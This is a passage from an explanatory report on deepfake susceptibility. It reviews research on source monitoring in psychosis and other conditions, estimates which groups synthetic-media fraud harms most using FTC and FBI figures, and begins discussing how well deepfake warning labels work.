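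Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. People with psychosis may have hallucinations, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking, or delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite evidence against them. Schizophrenia, the psychotic disorder that source monitoring researchers have studied most, affects about 1% of people.

### Reality monitoring in schizophrenia

In *Is it inside my head?*, Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues (2026) gave 23 patients and 24 healthy people a 24-word version of the test described earlier, in which participants later sort words into "heard", "imagined" and "new". Patients were worse at identifying the imagined words (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests). The groups did not differ significantly on the heard or new words.

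The usual theory is that patients mistake their own thoughts for something external. This experiment only partly supports it, because patients were not notably more likely to call imagined words "heard" than to call heard words "imagined". They may have forgotten some of the imagined words and called them new.

Across many studies, people with psychosis do moderately worse than healthy people on source monitoring tasks. *Understanding Source Monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022) found an overall gap of 0.46 standard deviations. The gap was largest, at 0.98, for accuracy on imagined material. If scores follow a bell curve, the overall gap means that about a third of patients do better than the average healthy person.

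A later meta-analysis, *The noise in our brain* (Damiani, Cavicchioli and colleagues, 2024), separated sensitivity from response bias. It found that patients were 0.65 standard deviations worse than healthy people at telling sources apart. Their response bias differed by nearly as much (0.59), but this difference was not statistically significant. Patients may therefore confuse inner and outer sources in both directions, rather than only being too ready to call things external.

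This may be a separate problem or part of a general difficulty with thinking and memory. *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* (Garrison, Fernandez-Egea and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 patients with 20 healthy people. Participants studied familiar word pairs such as "bacon and eggs". Sometimes they saw both words in full, and sometimes only the first letter of the second word, so they had to think of the rest. Either the participant or the researcher then read the pair aloud. Later, in a brain scanner, participants saw the first word and had to say either whether they had seen or imagined the second, or who had read the pair aloud.

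Patients were less accurate at reality monitoring (F(1,38) = 8.06, p = 0.007), a gap of about g = 0.88 for groups of this size, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.5. They also did worse on a working memory test that involved holding up to five letters in mind, but their scores on the two tests were not significantly correlated (r = 0.19). Both deficits went with unusual activity in the prefrontal cortex, near the front and midline for reality monitoring, and further back and towards the side for working memory.

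Garrison and colleagues conclude that reality monitoring is a distinct problem in schizophrenia. The brain scans support this better than the correlation does. The correlation comes from only 20 patients, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.58, and the two abilities might still overlap a good deal.

### Do people who hallucinate have the greatest difficulty?

Someone who mistakes their own inner speech for an outside sound will hear a voice. Reality monitoring should therefore be worst in patients who hallucinate, and Damiani and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis gives some support for this. Patients who hallucinated attributed their own thoughts or words to an outside source more often than patients who did not, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. Both groups had a psychotic illness, so psychotic illness in general is less likely to explain the difference.

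But an experiment on people in the early stages of psychosis found no such problem. In *Continuities and Discontinuities in the Cognitive Mechanisms*, Moseley, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2022) asked 31 patients who heard distressing voices, and 33 people who did not, to listen to some words and say others aloud. Later, the patients mistook an average of 8.7 of the 20 words they had spoken for recorded ones, compared with 10.5 in the other group. The difference was not significant, and the researchers had expected the patients to make more of these errors, not fewer. They suggest that the problem may appear only after a longer illness.

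The same patients did differ in what they heard at the time. When the researchers played bursts of noise, some containing faint speech, the patients reported speech in 41% of the bursts that had none, compared with 25% for the other participants. They were also worse at telling bursts with speech from bursts without it (d′ of 1.02 against 1.49).

Brain structure also links reality monitoring to hallucinations. The paracingulate sulcus is a fold near the midline of the frontal lobe that forms shortly before birth. Its length varies widely, and some healthy people have none. Garrison, Fernyhough and colleagues (2015), in *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain*, cite earlier work in which healthy people who lacked the fold on both sides of the brain did worse at reality monitoring. They then measured the fold in 113 patients with schizophrenia and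 40 healthy people.

The fold was 19 mm shorter, on average, in patients who had hallucinated than in patients who never had. For every 10 mm less on the left side, the odds of hallucinating were about 20% higher. But the fold's length cannot identify which individuals hallucinate. A statistical model based on the fold correctly classified 70.8% of patients, but 69.9% had hallucinated, so guessing that every patient had would have been almost as accurate. The researchers did not test these patients' reality monitoring.

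*Paracingulate Sulcus Morphology and Hallucinations in Clinical and Nonclinical Groups* (Garrison, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with three groups of 50, found a shorter fold only in patients. People who regularly heard voices but had no psychiatric diagnosis did not differ significantly from people who had never hallucinated. The researchers suggest that these undiagnosed voice-hearers may have unusually strong sensory activity, which even an intact reality monitoring system could mistake for a real voice.

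### Healthy people with psychosis-like traits

Schizotypy is a set of psychosis-like traits that vary across the general population, such as odd perceptions, unusual beliefs and disorganised thinking. If reality monitoring explained hallucinations in everyone, healthy people who report more odd perceptions should make more source errors.

In the largest test, *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (Moseley, Aleman and colleagues, 2021), 1,394 people completed questionnaires and tests, in person at 11 sites and online. The number of imagined words that people later claimed to have heard was unrelated to their hallucinatory experiences (r = 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.07). Fifty participants scored at least as high on unusual perceptions as the average patient with psychosis, so the sample did not lack such experiences. Smaller studies had similar results, including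 *Testing continuum models of psychosis* and *Intentional inhibition but not source memory is related to hallucination-proneness*.

Earlier evidence that healthy hallucination-prone people have a deficit was limited. Garrison and colleagues (2018) point out that a meta-analysis reporting such a difference relied on only three studies, one of them unpublished.

However, people in the large study who reported more hallucinatory experiences were slightly more likely to hear speech in pure noise (r = 0.14, about 2% of the variation). They seem to have needed less evidence before saying they heard speech, and were not clearly worse at telling speech from noise.

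Guessing may explain some of the conflicting results on source memory. Suppose two people each remember whether they heard or imagined 60% of the words in a test, and guess the rest. One guesses "heard" half the time and the other 80% of the time. The first will call 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the imagined words "heard", and the second 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. The second person seems to have a reality monitoring problem, but their memory is equally good. If half the words were heard, both people answer correctly 80% of the time.

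Schizotypy also has several dimensions, which a single score can hide. A better test would measure each dimension, estimate memory and guessing separately, and use two outside voices as well as two imagined ones. Researchers have piloted such a test on 40 people. Its questions about the two outside voices would be the most relevant to deepfakes.

Proneness to hallucinations and proneness to delusions may have opposite effects on how well people see detail. In *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs*, Davies, Teufel and Fletcher (2017) showed 38 healthy volunteers photographs reduced to patches of black and white. Hardly anyone can make out the person or animal in such a picture until they have seen the original photograph. Volunteers judged whether a dot lay on or off the hidden figure, before and after seeing the original. Some dots required only a rough sense of where the figure was, while others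 lay so close to its outline that volunteers needed to see fine detail.

Volunteers who were more prone to hallucinations than to delusions benefited more from seeing the original, even on fine detail. Those more prone to delusions benefited less on fine detail. If this pattern held for video, a hallucination-prone viewer who knew the mayor's face might quickly notice a small error in the fabricated confession, while a delusion-prone viewer might miss it.

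That goes well beyond the evidence, though. The two kinds of proneness were closely correlated (r = 0.67), and the contrast on fine detail appeared mainly when the analysis controlled for one while examining the other. Results like this can easily change in a new sample of 38.

### What carries over to deepfakes?

As explained earlier, even a person with perfect reality monitoring can believe a deepfake, so poor reality monitoring does not necessarily make that mistake more likely.

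Unusual perception does not always make people easier to mislead. In the main part of their study, Fivel and colleagues played vocal sounds such as cries and laughs through headphones, filtering some to create the illusion that they came from somewhere in a room. Healthy people heard 92% of the most realistic versions as coming from outside their heads, compared with 71% for patients. Patients were more likely to hear unfiltered sounds as external (22% against 14%). Performance on this task was unrelated to reality monitoring scores. The patients were less susceptible to the illusion, but this does not show that they would resist a cloned voice, because nobody asked them whether the sounds were genuine.

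Difficulty with external source monitoring, or telling two outside sources apart, would be more relevant to deepfakes. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* notes that patients with schizophrenia often have this difficulty too. But researchers have paid it less attention. Of 11 brain-imaging studies covered by *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia*, a review of patients and people at risk, only one asked participants to do this.

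*The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate* (Radaelli, Benedetti and colleagues, 2013) provides some further evidence. In the study, 98 patients and 50 healthy people filled in the missing letters of some words, saw pictures of other items, and heard the researcher read out the rest. They later said where each item had come from. The table shows average sensitivity (d′) for each source.

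| Group | Words completed | Pictures seen | Words heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, with delusions | 2.55 | 3.06 | 1.22 |
| Schizophrenia, without delusions | 2.13 | 3.20 | 1.34 |
| Past depression, with delusions | 2.68 | 3.87 | 1.41 |
| Past depression, without delusions | 1.16 | 4.03 | 1.78 |
| Healthy | 3.00 | 4.24 | 2.13 |

Patients with schizophrenia did worse than healthy people on all three sources, including the two external ones. Among those with delusions, the gap was about 1.2 standard deviations for words they had heard and 0.7 for words they had completed themselves. These scores also reflect item memory, because a patient who forgot a word completely could not name its source.

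The patients who heard voices in Moseley and colleagues' 2022 study had a related difficulty. They looked for repeats in a series of drawings. The researchers then told them to forget that series and look for repeats in a second one, which used the same drawings. Patients were more likely than other people to call a drawing a repeat the first time it appeared in the second series (d = 0.73), presumably because they remembered it from the first series. A person who confuses two sets of pictures seen minutes apart might also confuse a labelled deepfake with something from the news.

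Psychosis may therefore make people more likely to forget which clips carried a warning. That would fit prediction 3, which concerns people who bind content to source poorly, and would not depend on their mistaking imagination for perception.

### How psychosis could add to the risk

Imagined additions to a clip, such as the envelope of cash in the earlier example, are the most direct consequence of poor reality monitoring. The imaging review describes a study by Thoresen and colleagues in which patients were more likely than healthy people to say they had watched actions that they had only imagined. Additions could also arise during listening, since someone who tends to hear speech in noise might hear the word "bribe" in a muffled recording of the mayor that does not contain it. But both mistakes could happen just as easily with a genuine recording.

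A delusion could also give a fabricated clip a special meaning. Suppose a man believes that the mayor is having him followed. He may take the mayor's fabricated confession as proof that the mayor is corrupt and dangerous. If a friend shows him that the video is fake, he may decide that the mayor's agents made it to taunt him. He would have judged the recording correctly and still be more frightened. Standard detection tests would not measure this harm, and an "AI-generated" label might not prevent it.

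Other patients may reject genuine recordings. Some people with psychosis believe that an impostor has replaced a family member. A woman with this delusion could dismiss a video call from her sister as a deepfake, and the sister would find it harder to reassure her now that convincing fakes exist. In a detection test, the woman's distrust might be mistaken for skill, as with the suspicious viewer described earlier.

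The examples involving delusions are conjectures based on the symptoms, and we cannot say how often such cases occur.

### Other reasons why patients might do worse

Suppose a future study found that patients with schizophrenia were worse at spotting deepfakes. Poor reality monitoring would be only one possible reason.

Medication is another confound. Every patient in the 2017 imaging study was taking antipsychotic drugs, and had been on medication for an average of 12 years. Some of these drugs cause drowsiness, which could make it harder to concentrate on a video. Studies of healthy people with psychosis-like traits avoid this problem, and they mostly find no reality monitoring deficit. That could mean the drugs contribute to the deficit in patients, but it could equally mean that only more serious illness causes it. Comparing medicated patients who do and do not hallucinate is more informative,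 if they take similar drugs at similar doses.

General cognitive difficulties could also lower detection scores. Someone who reasons more slowly or loses concentration might miss a flaw in a deepfake without confusing imagination with perception. The imaging study's patients matched the healthy group on verbal IQ but scored lower on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns (99 against 112). They were stable and high-functioning, so other patients may have greater difficulties.

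Many of the studies are too small to settle such questions. If the true gap between patients and healthy people is 0.46 standard deviations, a study with 20 people in each group has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Studies that do find one will tend to overestimate it. The early psychosis study, with just over 30 people in each group, would miss a gap of that size more than half the time, so its null result is inconclusive.

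### Does prediction 5 hold?

Prediction 5 was that people with reality monitoring deficits would confuse imagined and watched events, and that any greater tendency to accept deepfakes would be an indirect effect. The first part has fair support, but the second is untested. Patients with schizophrenia have particular trouble identifying imagined material, and in at least one experiment they mistook imagined actions for watched ones. But not every group of patients shows the deficit, and nobody seems to have tested for this confusion with synthetic clips.

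To test both, researchers could ask patients and healthy people of similar general ability to judge whether clips are genuine or synthetic. Participants would then imagine extra details for some clips, and a week later say which details they had seen and which they had imagined. According to prediction 5, the groups should differ more in their memory for the details than in their judgement of the clips.

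### Depression and post-traumatic stress

The depressed patients in Radaelli and colleagues' study had been well for at least a year, so the results concern people with a history of depression. Patients who had never had delusions scored about half a standard deviation below healthy people on words they had heard. On words they had completed themselves, their average was far below that of healthy people (1.16 against 3.00), yet Radaelli and colleagues describe the two groups' performance as similar. The patients' scores varied about three times as much as healthy people's, so a few extreme results or an error in the table may explain the low average.

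The main finding was that patients who had been delusional while depressed had a laxer criterion for words they had completed themselves, as did delusional patients with schizophrenia. In the paper, a lax criterion means being readier to attribute an item to that source, so these patients seem to have been quick to claim words as their own, which is the opposite of hearing one's own thoughts as a voice.

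The study did not use synthetic media. Bookbinder and Brainerd's review, which linked lasting low mood to more false memories, gives a better reason for concern about depression, but it also provides no direct evidence about deepfakes.

For post-traumatic stress disorder, we cannot say how large any source monitoring deficit is, and we know of no deepfake study in people with the disorder. Flashbacks give little reason to expect them to accept a fabricated event, because a person having a flashback usually relives something that really happened, and the confusion is about whether it is happening now. A realistic fake of an assault could still greatly distress someone who has survived one, even if they know at once that it is fake.

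### Dissociation and obsessive-compulsive disorder

People who dissociate may feel detached from themselves or their surroundings, become so absorbed that they lose track of what is around them, or have gaps in their memory. *Reality monitoring across disorders of reality* (2026) combined four studies with 482 participants and found that people who dissociated more were slightly worse at reality monitoring. The abstract gives the correlation as −0.013, with an interval from −0.22 to −0.04. The correlation lies outside the interval, so there must be an error, and the intended figure was probably −0.13. None of the four studies included people with a dissociative disorder.

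*Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms* reports that people who dissociated more were worse at identifying items they had produced themselves (r = −0.24) and tended to attribute them to the experimenter. They were not significantly worse at identifying items the experimenter had provided (r = −0.06). Errors on their own items were associated with absorption and memory gaps, but not with feelings of detachment. A deepfake resembles the experimenter's items more than the participant's own, so these results give little reason to expect that dissociation makes people more likely to accept one as real.

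People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often doubt whether they have done something, such as locking the front door, or only thought about doing it. Research on their source monitoring has produced mixed results. In a direct comparison, patients with this disorder and those with schizophrenia both had difficulty with internal source monitoring, but only the patients with schizophrenia had a reality monitoring deficit. We do not have a reliable estimate of the size of either difference.

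People can distrust their memory without having a poor one. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might remember that a fake video of the mayor carried a warning, doubt that memory, and go back to check several times. The checking could protect them from being fooled but take up much of their evening. We know of no studies that used synthetic media with people who have dissociative or obsessive-compulsive disorders.

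### Autism

*Two Faces of a Coin?* (Damiani, Guiot and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 studies of source monitoring in autism. Autistic participants did worse in nine of them. The other six found no reduction, which is too many to ignore, and a count of studies doesn't show the average size of the difference.

The evidence on synthetic faces is much weaker. Waters (2025), in *Uncanny or Not?*, analysed 57 comments from a Reddit forum by people who said they were autistic. The commenters described the "uncanny valley", the unease many people feel at faces that look almost human. Eight said they never felt it, and two reported particular discomfort with AI-generated content. Some felt more unease at real faces than at artificial ones.

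These comments cannot show whether autistic people are better or worse at spotting fakes. Waters chose the most detailed comments from 180 and had no comparison group. Unease is also different from detection, because someone may notice that a generated face has mismatched earrings and still feel comfortable with it.

Waters also describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which 26 autistic and 26 typically developing children, aged five to eight, chose between faces that the researchers had altered by computer. The typically developing children showed the uncanny valley effect and the autistic children did not. The experiment compared the two groups directly, but it measured their reactions to the faces, so it leaves open whether either group could have identified the altered ones.

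### Damage to the frontal lobes

Confabulation is common after damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. A person who confabulates might watch the mayor's confession and later say, sincerely, that the mayor confessed to them over lunch. This would be a serious source error, but it could also happen with a genuine recording. Most of the evidence comes from patients with widely varying injuries, so a single effect size would mean little.

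Frontal damage could also affect how people judge media while viewing it. Frei and colleagues linked a gambling game to skill at spotting deepfake faces. Psychologists originally devised this kind of game to study people with frontal injuries, who often keep making choices that lose them money. But Frei and colleagues did not set out to test people with brain injuries, so their result is only a reason to study them. We know of no study that has done so.

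### The cost of calling patients gullible

Assuming that patients are easily fooled could harm them. If a man with schizophrenia tells a nurse that someone is sending him threats in his brother's voice, the nurse may assume he is hallucinating and never ask to hear the messages. Police might dismiss a genuine recording of an assault because the woman who made it has a history of psychosis. Worried relatives might take away the phone a patient relies on to keep in touch with friends.

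A diagnosis is a poor predictor of whether a particular person will be fooled. Many patients do better than the average healthy person on source monitoring tests, and those tests don't measure deepfake detection. Most people do little better than chance on difficult fakes, so patients could hardly do much worse than everyone else.

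## Which groups does synthetic media threaten most?

Nobody can yet reliably rank groups by how much synthetic media harms them. Older people have the largest documented fraud losses, but this may reflect their wealth as much as how easily they are fooled. For most other groups, at least one number needed for a comparison is missing.

### Why susceptibility alone does not rank groups

Someone who would believe any cloned voice loses nothing if no fraudster ever rings. A comparison between groups therefore needs three quantities:

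expected harm = exposure × chance of being deceived × loss if deceived

Exposure is how often people in the group encounter a harmful fake. The chance of being deceived has to include acting on the fake as well as believing it, but detection tests measure only belief.

In this invented example, fraudsters use cloned voices to ask two groups for money.

| Group | Calls per 100 people a year | Chance of paying | Loss per victim | Expected loss per person |
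|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4 | 10% | $400 | $1.60 |
| Retired homeowners | 10 | 5% | $8,000 | $40 |

The students are twice as likely to pay, but the homeowners lose 25 times as much on average. Even if training halved the homeowners' chance of paying, their average loss would still be $20, more than 12 times the students' average.

Multiplying averages can also misstate the expected loss, because fraudsters choose whom to call. Suppose the richer half of the homeowners get 18 calls per 100 people and lose $14,000 when they pay, while the other half get 2 calls per 100 and lose $2,000. The averages are still 10 calls and $8,000, but the expected loss rises from $40 to $64.

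Money is also a crude measure of harm. The $400 a student loses might be the month's rent, while a homeowner might never have spent the $8,000 they lose. A sexual or defamatory deepfake harms the person it depicts regardless of who believes it, so the formula does not cover that person.

### How little a group average says about one person

The age gap in spontaneous false memories was g = 0.538 in the meta-analysis by Huan and colleagues. If scores in both age groups follow a normal curve with equal spread, and Φ(x) is the share of such a curve that lies below x standard deviations, then

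share of older adults above the younger average = Φ(0.538) ≈ 70%

overlap between the two groups = 2Φ(−0.538 ÷ 2) ≈ 79%

chance that a random older adult scores above a random younger one = Φ(0.538 ÷ √2) ≈ 65%

A higher score means more false memories. The second line halves the gap between the averages because the two curves cross midway between them. The third divides the gap by √2 because the difference between two random people varies more than one person's score does. About 30% of older adults would have fewer false memories than the average younger adult. With equal numbers in each group, age group would account for only about 7% of the variation in people's scores.

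Suppose a bank wants to run extra checks on customers who are as prone to false memories as the most prone tenth of younger adults. On the same assumptions, about 23% of older adults are that prone. If the bank checks every older customer, 77% of those checks will be unnecessary. If it also has three younger customers for every older one, it will miss 57% of the prone customers, because every 400 customers will include 30 prone younger people and only 23 prone older ones.

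In practice the bank would probably do worse, because a tendency to misremember word lists differs from a tendency to obey a cloned voice. Alberts and Castel tested participants' memory for which faces belonged to scammers and gave them a questionnaire on habits such as answering the phone to unknown callers. The questionnaire answers did not help predict how well participants remembered which faces were scammers' (p = 0.71). The questionnaire had only five items and relied on self-report, but a memory test and a test of risky habits may well identify different people.

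Age might still be a reasonable guide to where to advertise a fraud helpline, because showing the advert to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but age is a poor reason to block someone's payments.

### Older people and fraud

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, five times the total for 2020. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, explains that this figure is incomplete because only about 46% of fraud reports include the person's age and most victims never report. The FTC estimates the true loss at $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, so the reported losses could be anywhere from 2.5% to 23% of the total.

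A small share of older fraud victims account for most of the money lost. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), the 6,769 older people who reported losing $100,000 or more filed 6% of the age group's loss reports but accounted for 70% of the money. They lost roughly $310,000 each on average, compared with about $7,700 for the other victims. Novak (2026) reports in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that the median loss was only $2,000 even among people aged 80 and over, and that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about half of the country's wealth. Older people as a group therefore have a high loss term in the formula, mainly because of a minority with large savings.

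Cloned voices would be most useful to fraudsters who impersonate someone. Older people reported losing $448 million to government impersonators and $422 million to business impersonators in 2025. Across all ages, reported losses to imposters reached $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the FTC (2026). These figures don't measure how much synthetic media contributed, because the FTC's report on older adults has no data on AI and a fraudster can pose as a tax official with only a script.

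The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime, does count cases in which AI came up.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | All complainants | Aged 60 and over | Share aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 201,266 | 20% |
| All losses | $20.9 billion | $7.7 billion | 37% |
| AI-related complaints | 22,364 | 3,143 | 14% |
| AI-related losses | $893 million | $352 million | 39% |

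(About a fifth of all complainants gave no age, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.)

Older people reported average losses of about $112,000 per AI-related complaint, four times the $28,000 average for everyone else. But they filed a smaller share of AI-related complaints than of all complaints. They may encounter less AI fraud, or they may recognise it less often. The FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Some others probably mistake a human impersonator's voice for an AI-generated one.

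"AI-related" also covers much more than synthetic media. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, and the fraudsters use AI to write chat messages as well as to fake celebrity videos. Scammers do clone grandchildren's voices to deceive grandparents, but victims attributed just over $5 million, less than 1% of the total, to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble.

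Evidence conflicts on whether older people are more likely to be deceived once a fraudster reaches them. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, shows that in 2024 adults under 60 were more likely than older ones to report losing money, although the median loss rose with age. In 2025 data from the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation that collects scam reports, people aged 65 and over were instead the most likely of any age group to have lost money when a scammer targeted them (BBB, 2026).

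Both could be true. How often people report a loss depends on how many scams they encounter as well as how often they are deceived, and younger adults might encounter more. The Better Business Bureau's figures cover only people who reported a scam, so they come closer to isolating deception, but they also depend on who reports scams they resisted. Older people report failed attempts more readily, at least to the FTC. If they do the same with the Better Business Bureau, its figures understate how often older people lose money relative to younger people.

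Surveys avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on people filing complaints. In one by AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, 41% of adults aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of younger adults. But the older group had had more years in which to be defrauded, and the survey counted stolen personal information as well as stolen money.

The type of scam also matters, so a group can be at high risk from one kind of fake and at low risk from another. Older people were about four times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to tech support scams in 2025, according to Novak, and five times as likely in 2024, according to the FTC (2025). Younger adults were much more likely to report losses to online shopping and job scams.

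An experiment by Vyshnevetska and colleagues gives some reason for concern about older adults and cloned voices. The Psychonomic Society's *Deepfake, earwitnesses, and discrimination* reports that listeners aged 65 to 83 were worse than those aged 19 to 35 at judging whether two recordings came from the same speaker. Listeners were also more inclined to answer "same speaker" when the voices were young, as a grandchild's would be. However, comparing two recordings is different from recognising a grandchild's familiar voice.

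Nobody knows how many older people receive a call in a cloned voice, or how many of them hang up. The $5 million in distress scams could therefore come from a small number of calls that nearly always work or a huge number that nearly always fail, and these two cases would need different responses.

### Witnesses, suspects and jurors

A fabricated recording in a criminal case could send someone to prison, so the potential loss is very large. The other two terms are almost entirely unknown. *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings* (2025), a review of documented cases and psychological research, reports that no study has directly tested whether AI-generated evidence distorts memory or elicits false confessions.

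The experiments with doctored gambling videos described earlier make both effects plausible, but their participants had little to lose. A suspect in a real interrogation has a much stronger reason to trust their own memory over the video, but is also under much more pressure to abandon that memory.

Source monitoring theory applies most directly to witnesses. A shop assistant who sees a robbery and then watches an AI-altered clip of it before speaking to the police could easily confuse what they saw in person with what they saw in the clip.

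Fraudsters who pose as police officers often ring older people, and a court may later ask the victim to identify the caller by voice alone. Vyshnevetska and colleagues suggest that such witnesses may find it harder to tell speakers apart when they are young or female, especially in poor recordings. If the caller used a cloned voice, even a witness with perfect hearing and memory could identify the wrong person, because the voice would match that of someone who never made the call.

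The court decides which recordings jurors see. We have no reason to think jurors are more gullible than other adults, but their mistakes harm someone else. A defendant may go to prison for a crime that never happened if jurors accept a fabricated recording, and an attacker may be acquitted if they have heard so much about deepfakes that they reject genuine footage of the assault. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how often fabricated recordings reach a courtroom and how often jurors then believe them.

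### Blind and low-vision people

Someone who cannot see a video has to judge it by its sound. In a survey of 12 studies of cloned and synthetic voices, Gohsen and colleagues found two that tested blind or low-vision listeners. Those listeners were between 50% and 60% accurate, while many of the other studies reported accuracy of 60% to 80%.

This does not show that blind people are worse at it. The general public did no better in the survey of more than 3,000 people described earlier. The system that produced the voices can change average accuracy by up to 20%, enough to explain the whole difference. In one of the two studies, listeners also heard the clips through video-conferencing software, which may have distorted them. A fair comparison would give blind and sighted listeners the same clips on the same equipment.

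Sight may help less than one would expect. Even people who could both see and hear a video did little better than chance in the coin-toss study, so a blind listener may lose little by not seeing the mayor's badly synchronised lips. On the telephone, sighted people can't see the speaker either. In one of the studies of blind and low-vision people, listeners said they relied on cues including breathing, pauses, filler words and echo. Current systems can imitate breathing, so blind and low-vision listeners may lose some of these cues as the technology improves.

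Many blind people also listen to synthetic speech every day, because screen readers use it. This could make them better at noticing a generated voice or make such a voice seem unremarkable. Their larger disadvantage might be in checking a clip after hearing it, if they can't easily inspect the account that posted it or read a warning printed on the picture.

Exposure and loss are both missing here. The FBI's report breaks complaints down by age and state, but not by disability.

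### People listening in a foreign language

The coin-toss study found that not knowing the language lowers detection accuracy only slightly. Gohsen and colleagues cite another study in which native speakers had an advantage, but neither result suggests that language alone makes people easy targets.

Exposure to fraud may matter more than the ability to judge a voice. The FBI has warned that criminals pose as American health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers living in the United States. If the fraudsters speak Chinese, their victims can judge the voice as well as any native speaker. Poor English might still harm them later, when they need to phone the real insurer to ask whether the call was genuine.

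A cloned voice can hardly persuade people to make a bank transfer if they understand none of the words, but these people may rely on subtitles to follow a foreign politician's speech. False subtitles on a genuine recording could mislead them as effectively as a deepfake would. There are no figures for this group either on how often people encounter such fakes or what they lose.

### Children and people with dementia

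Children and people with dementia often rely on someone else to check whether a message is genuine, so the harm a fake does them depends partly on who is nearby.

In 2025 the FBI received 355 AI-related complaints from people under 18, with losses of $126,391, or about $356 per complaint, compared with $112,000 for people aged 60 and over. Children have little money to lose, so these figures barely measure how much synthetic media harms them. Of the 13,168 complaints from under-18s about all kinds of internet crime, 5,151 concerned extortion. The FBI describes offenders who say they already have a revealing picture of a child and will share it unless the child sends more. A generated picture would serve the same purpose. The child could know it was fake and still give in, for fear that classmates would believe it.

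The FBI also notes that shame and fear often stop victims of this crime from reporting it, so exposure is unknown and probably higher than reported. The chance of being deceived is only partly known. The American middle school students who judged videos about climate change scored about as well as adults overall, but those videos contained no threats.

For people with dementia, all three terms are uncertain. Official figures that group victims by age don't separate healthy 80-year-olds from those with Alzheimer's disease, and people who have forgotten a call can't report it. The loss also depends a good deal on who controls the money. A man who believes every caller may lose everything if he manages his own accounts, but nothing if his daughter manages them.

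Fraudsters try to stop victims from checking with relatives. Novak describes a woman in her seventies who lost $175,000 to people impersonating the actor Johnny Depp. They told her to keep the payments secret from her family. Nothing suggests that she had dementia or that the fraudsters used a deepfake, but the same instruction would be especially dangerous for someone whose relatives are their only means of checking.

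### Does it make sense to single out groups at all?

Searching for vulnerable groups may be a mistake. When fakes are good enough, nearly everyone is close to chance at spotting them, and the differences between groups become too small to matter.

The formula supports much of this argument. Suppose one group catches 54% of fakes and another catches 50%. They miss 46% and 50%, so all else being equal, the second group's expected harm is only about 9% higher. The fourfold difference in average AI-related losses between older people and everyone else is far larger. As fakes improve, groups should become more similar in how often they misjudge them, and exposure and loss will then determine which groups suffer most.

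Focusing on one group would also neglect most of the damage. People who were under 60 or gave no age account for 61% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Businesses had some of the highest average losses. In 135 complaints, criminals used AI in schemes that trick firms into sending money, for example with an email or a cloned voice that imitates the chief executive. Those losses averaged about $224,000, twice the average for older people. The employees who made the payments were not necessarily gullible, since they only needed access to the firm's money.

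Detection tests alone do not justify treating everyone as equally vulnerable. Two people who are equally unable to hear that a voice is cloned may differ in whether they live alone, whether they can move their savings within minutes, and whether they think to ring back. Crude fakes also remain in circulation, and group differences can be large when fakes are easier to spot, as the age gap in Kim and Kim's study of AI portraits suggests. Differences in memory for labels might also last long after differences in detection have disappeared, because forgetting a label does not depend on how realistic the clip was.

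We think the evidence favours protecting everyone by default and adding protection where exposure or potential loss is high. A large transfer to a new account, a recording that could convict someone, and having nobody to ask are all better reasons for extra care than a person's age.

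## Which protections work, and for whom?

Warnings make people less likely to believe a deepfake, and short lessons help them spot one. Neither is fully effective, and the benefit of a lesson may fade within two weeks. Protections that do not require anyone to recognise or remember a fake, such as ringing a caller back, look more promising for people with a lot to lose. But the case for them rests mostly on reasoning, because the best trials have tested warnings and lessons. Those trials also recruited adults in general, so they provide little evidence about vulnerable groups.

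### Labels and warnings

A label is mainly meant to keep viewers from misjudging a video as they watch it, since they may not be able to see for themselves that it is fake. It can also limit harmful beliefs if viewers disregard a video they know to be fake. The experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues cannot show how many false memories labels prevented, because every group saw the labels.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a video much like the mayor's. In it, a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Before watching, some viewers read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific one that said "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Viewers then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty)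 to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table shows results from the second of three experiments, which had 275 participants.

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
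| Genuine | General | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Genuine | Specific (and wrong) | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Confession drowned out by noise | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised guilt ratings by 2.43 points compared with the video with the inaudible confession. The specific warning reduced this increase to 0.91 points, removing about 63% of the effect.

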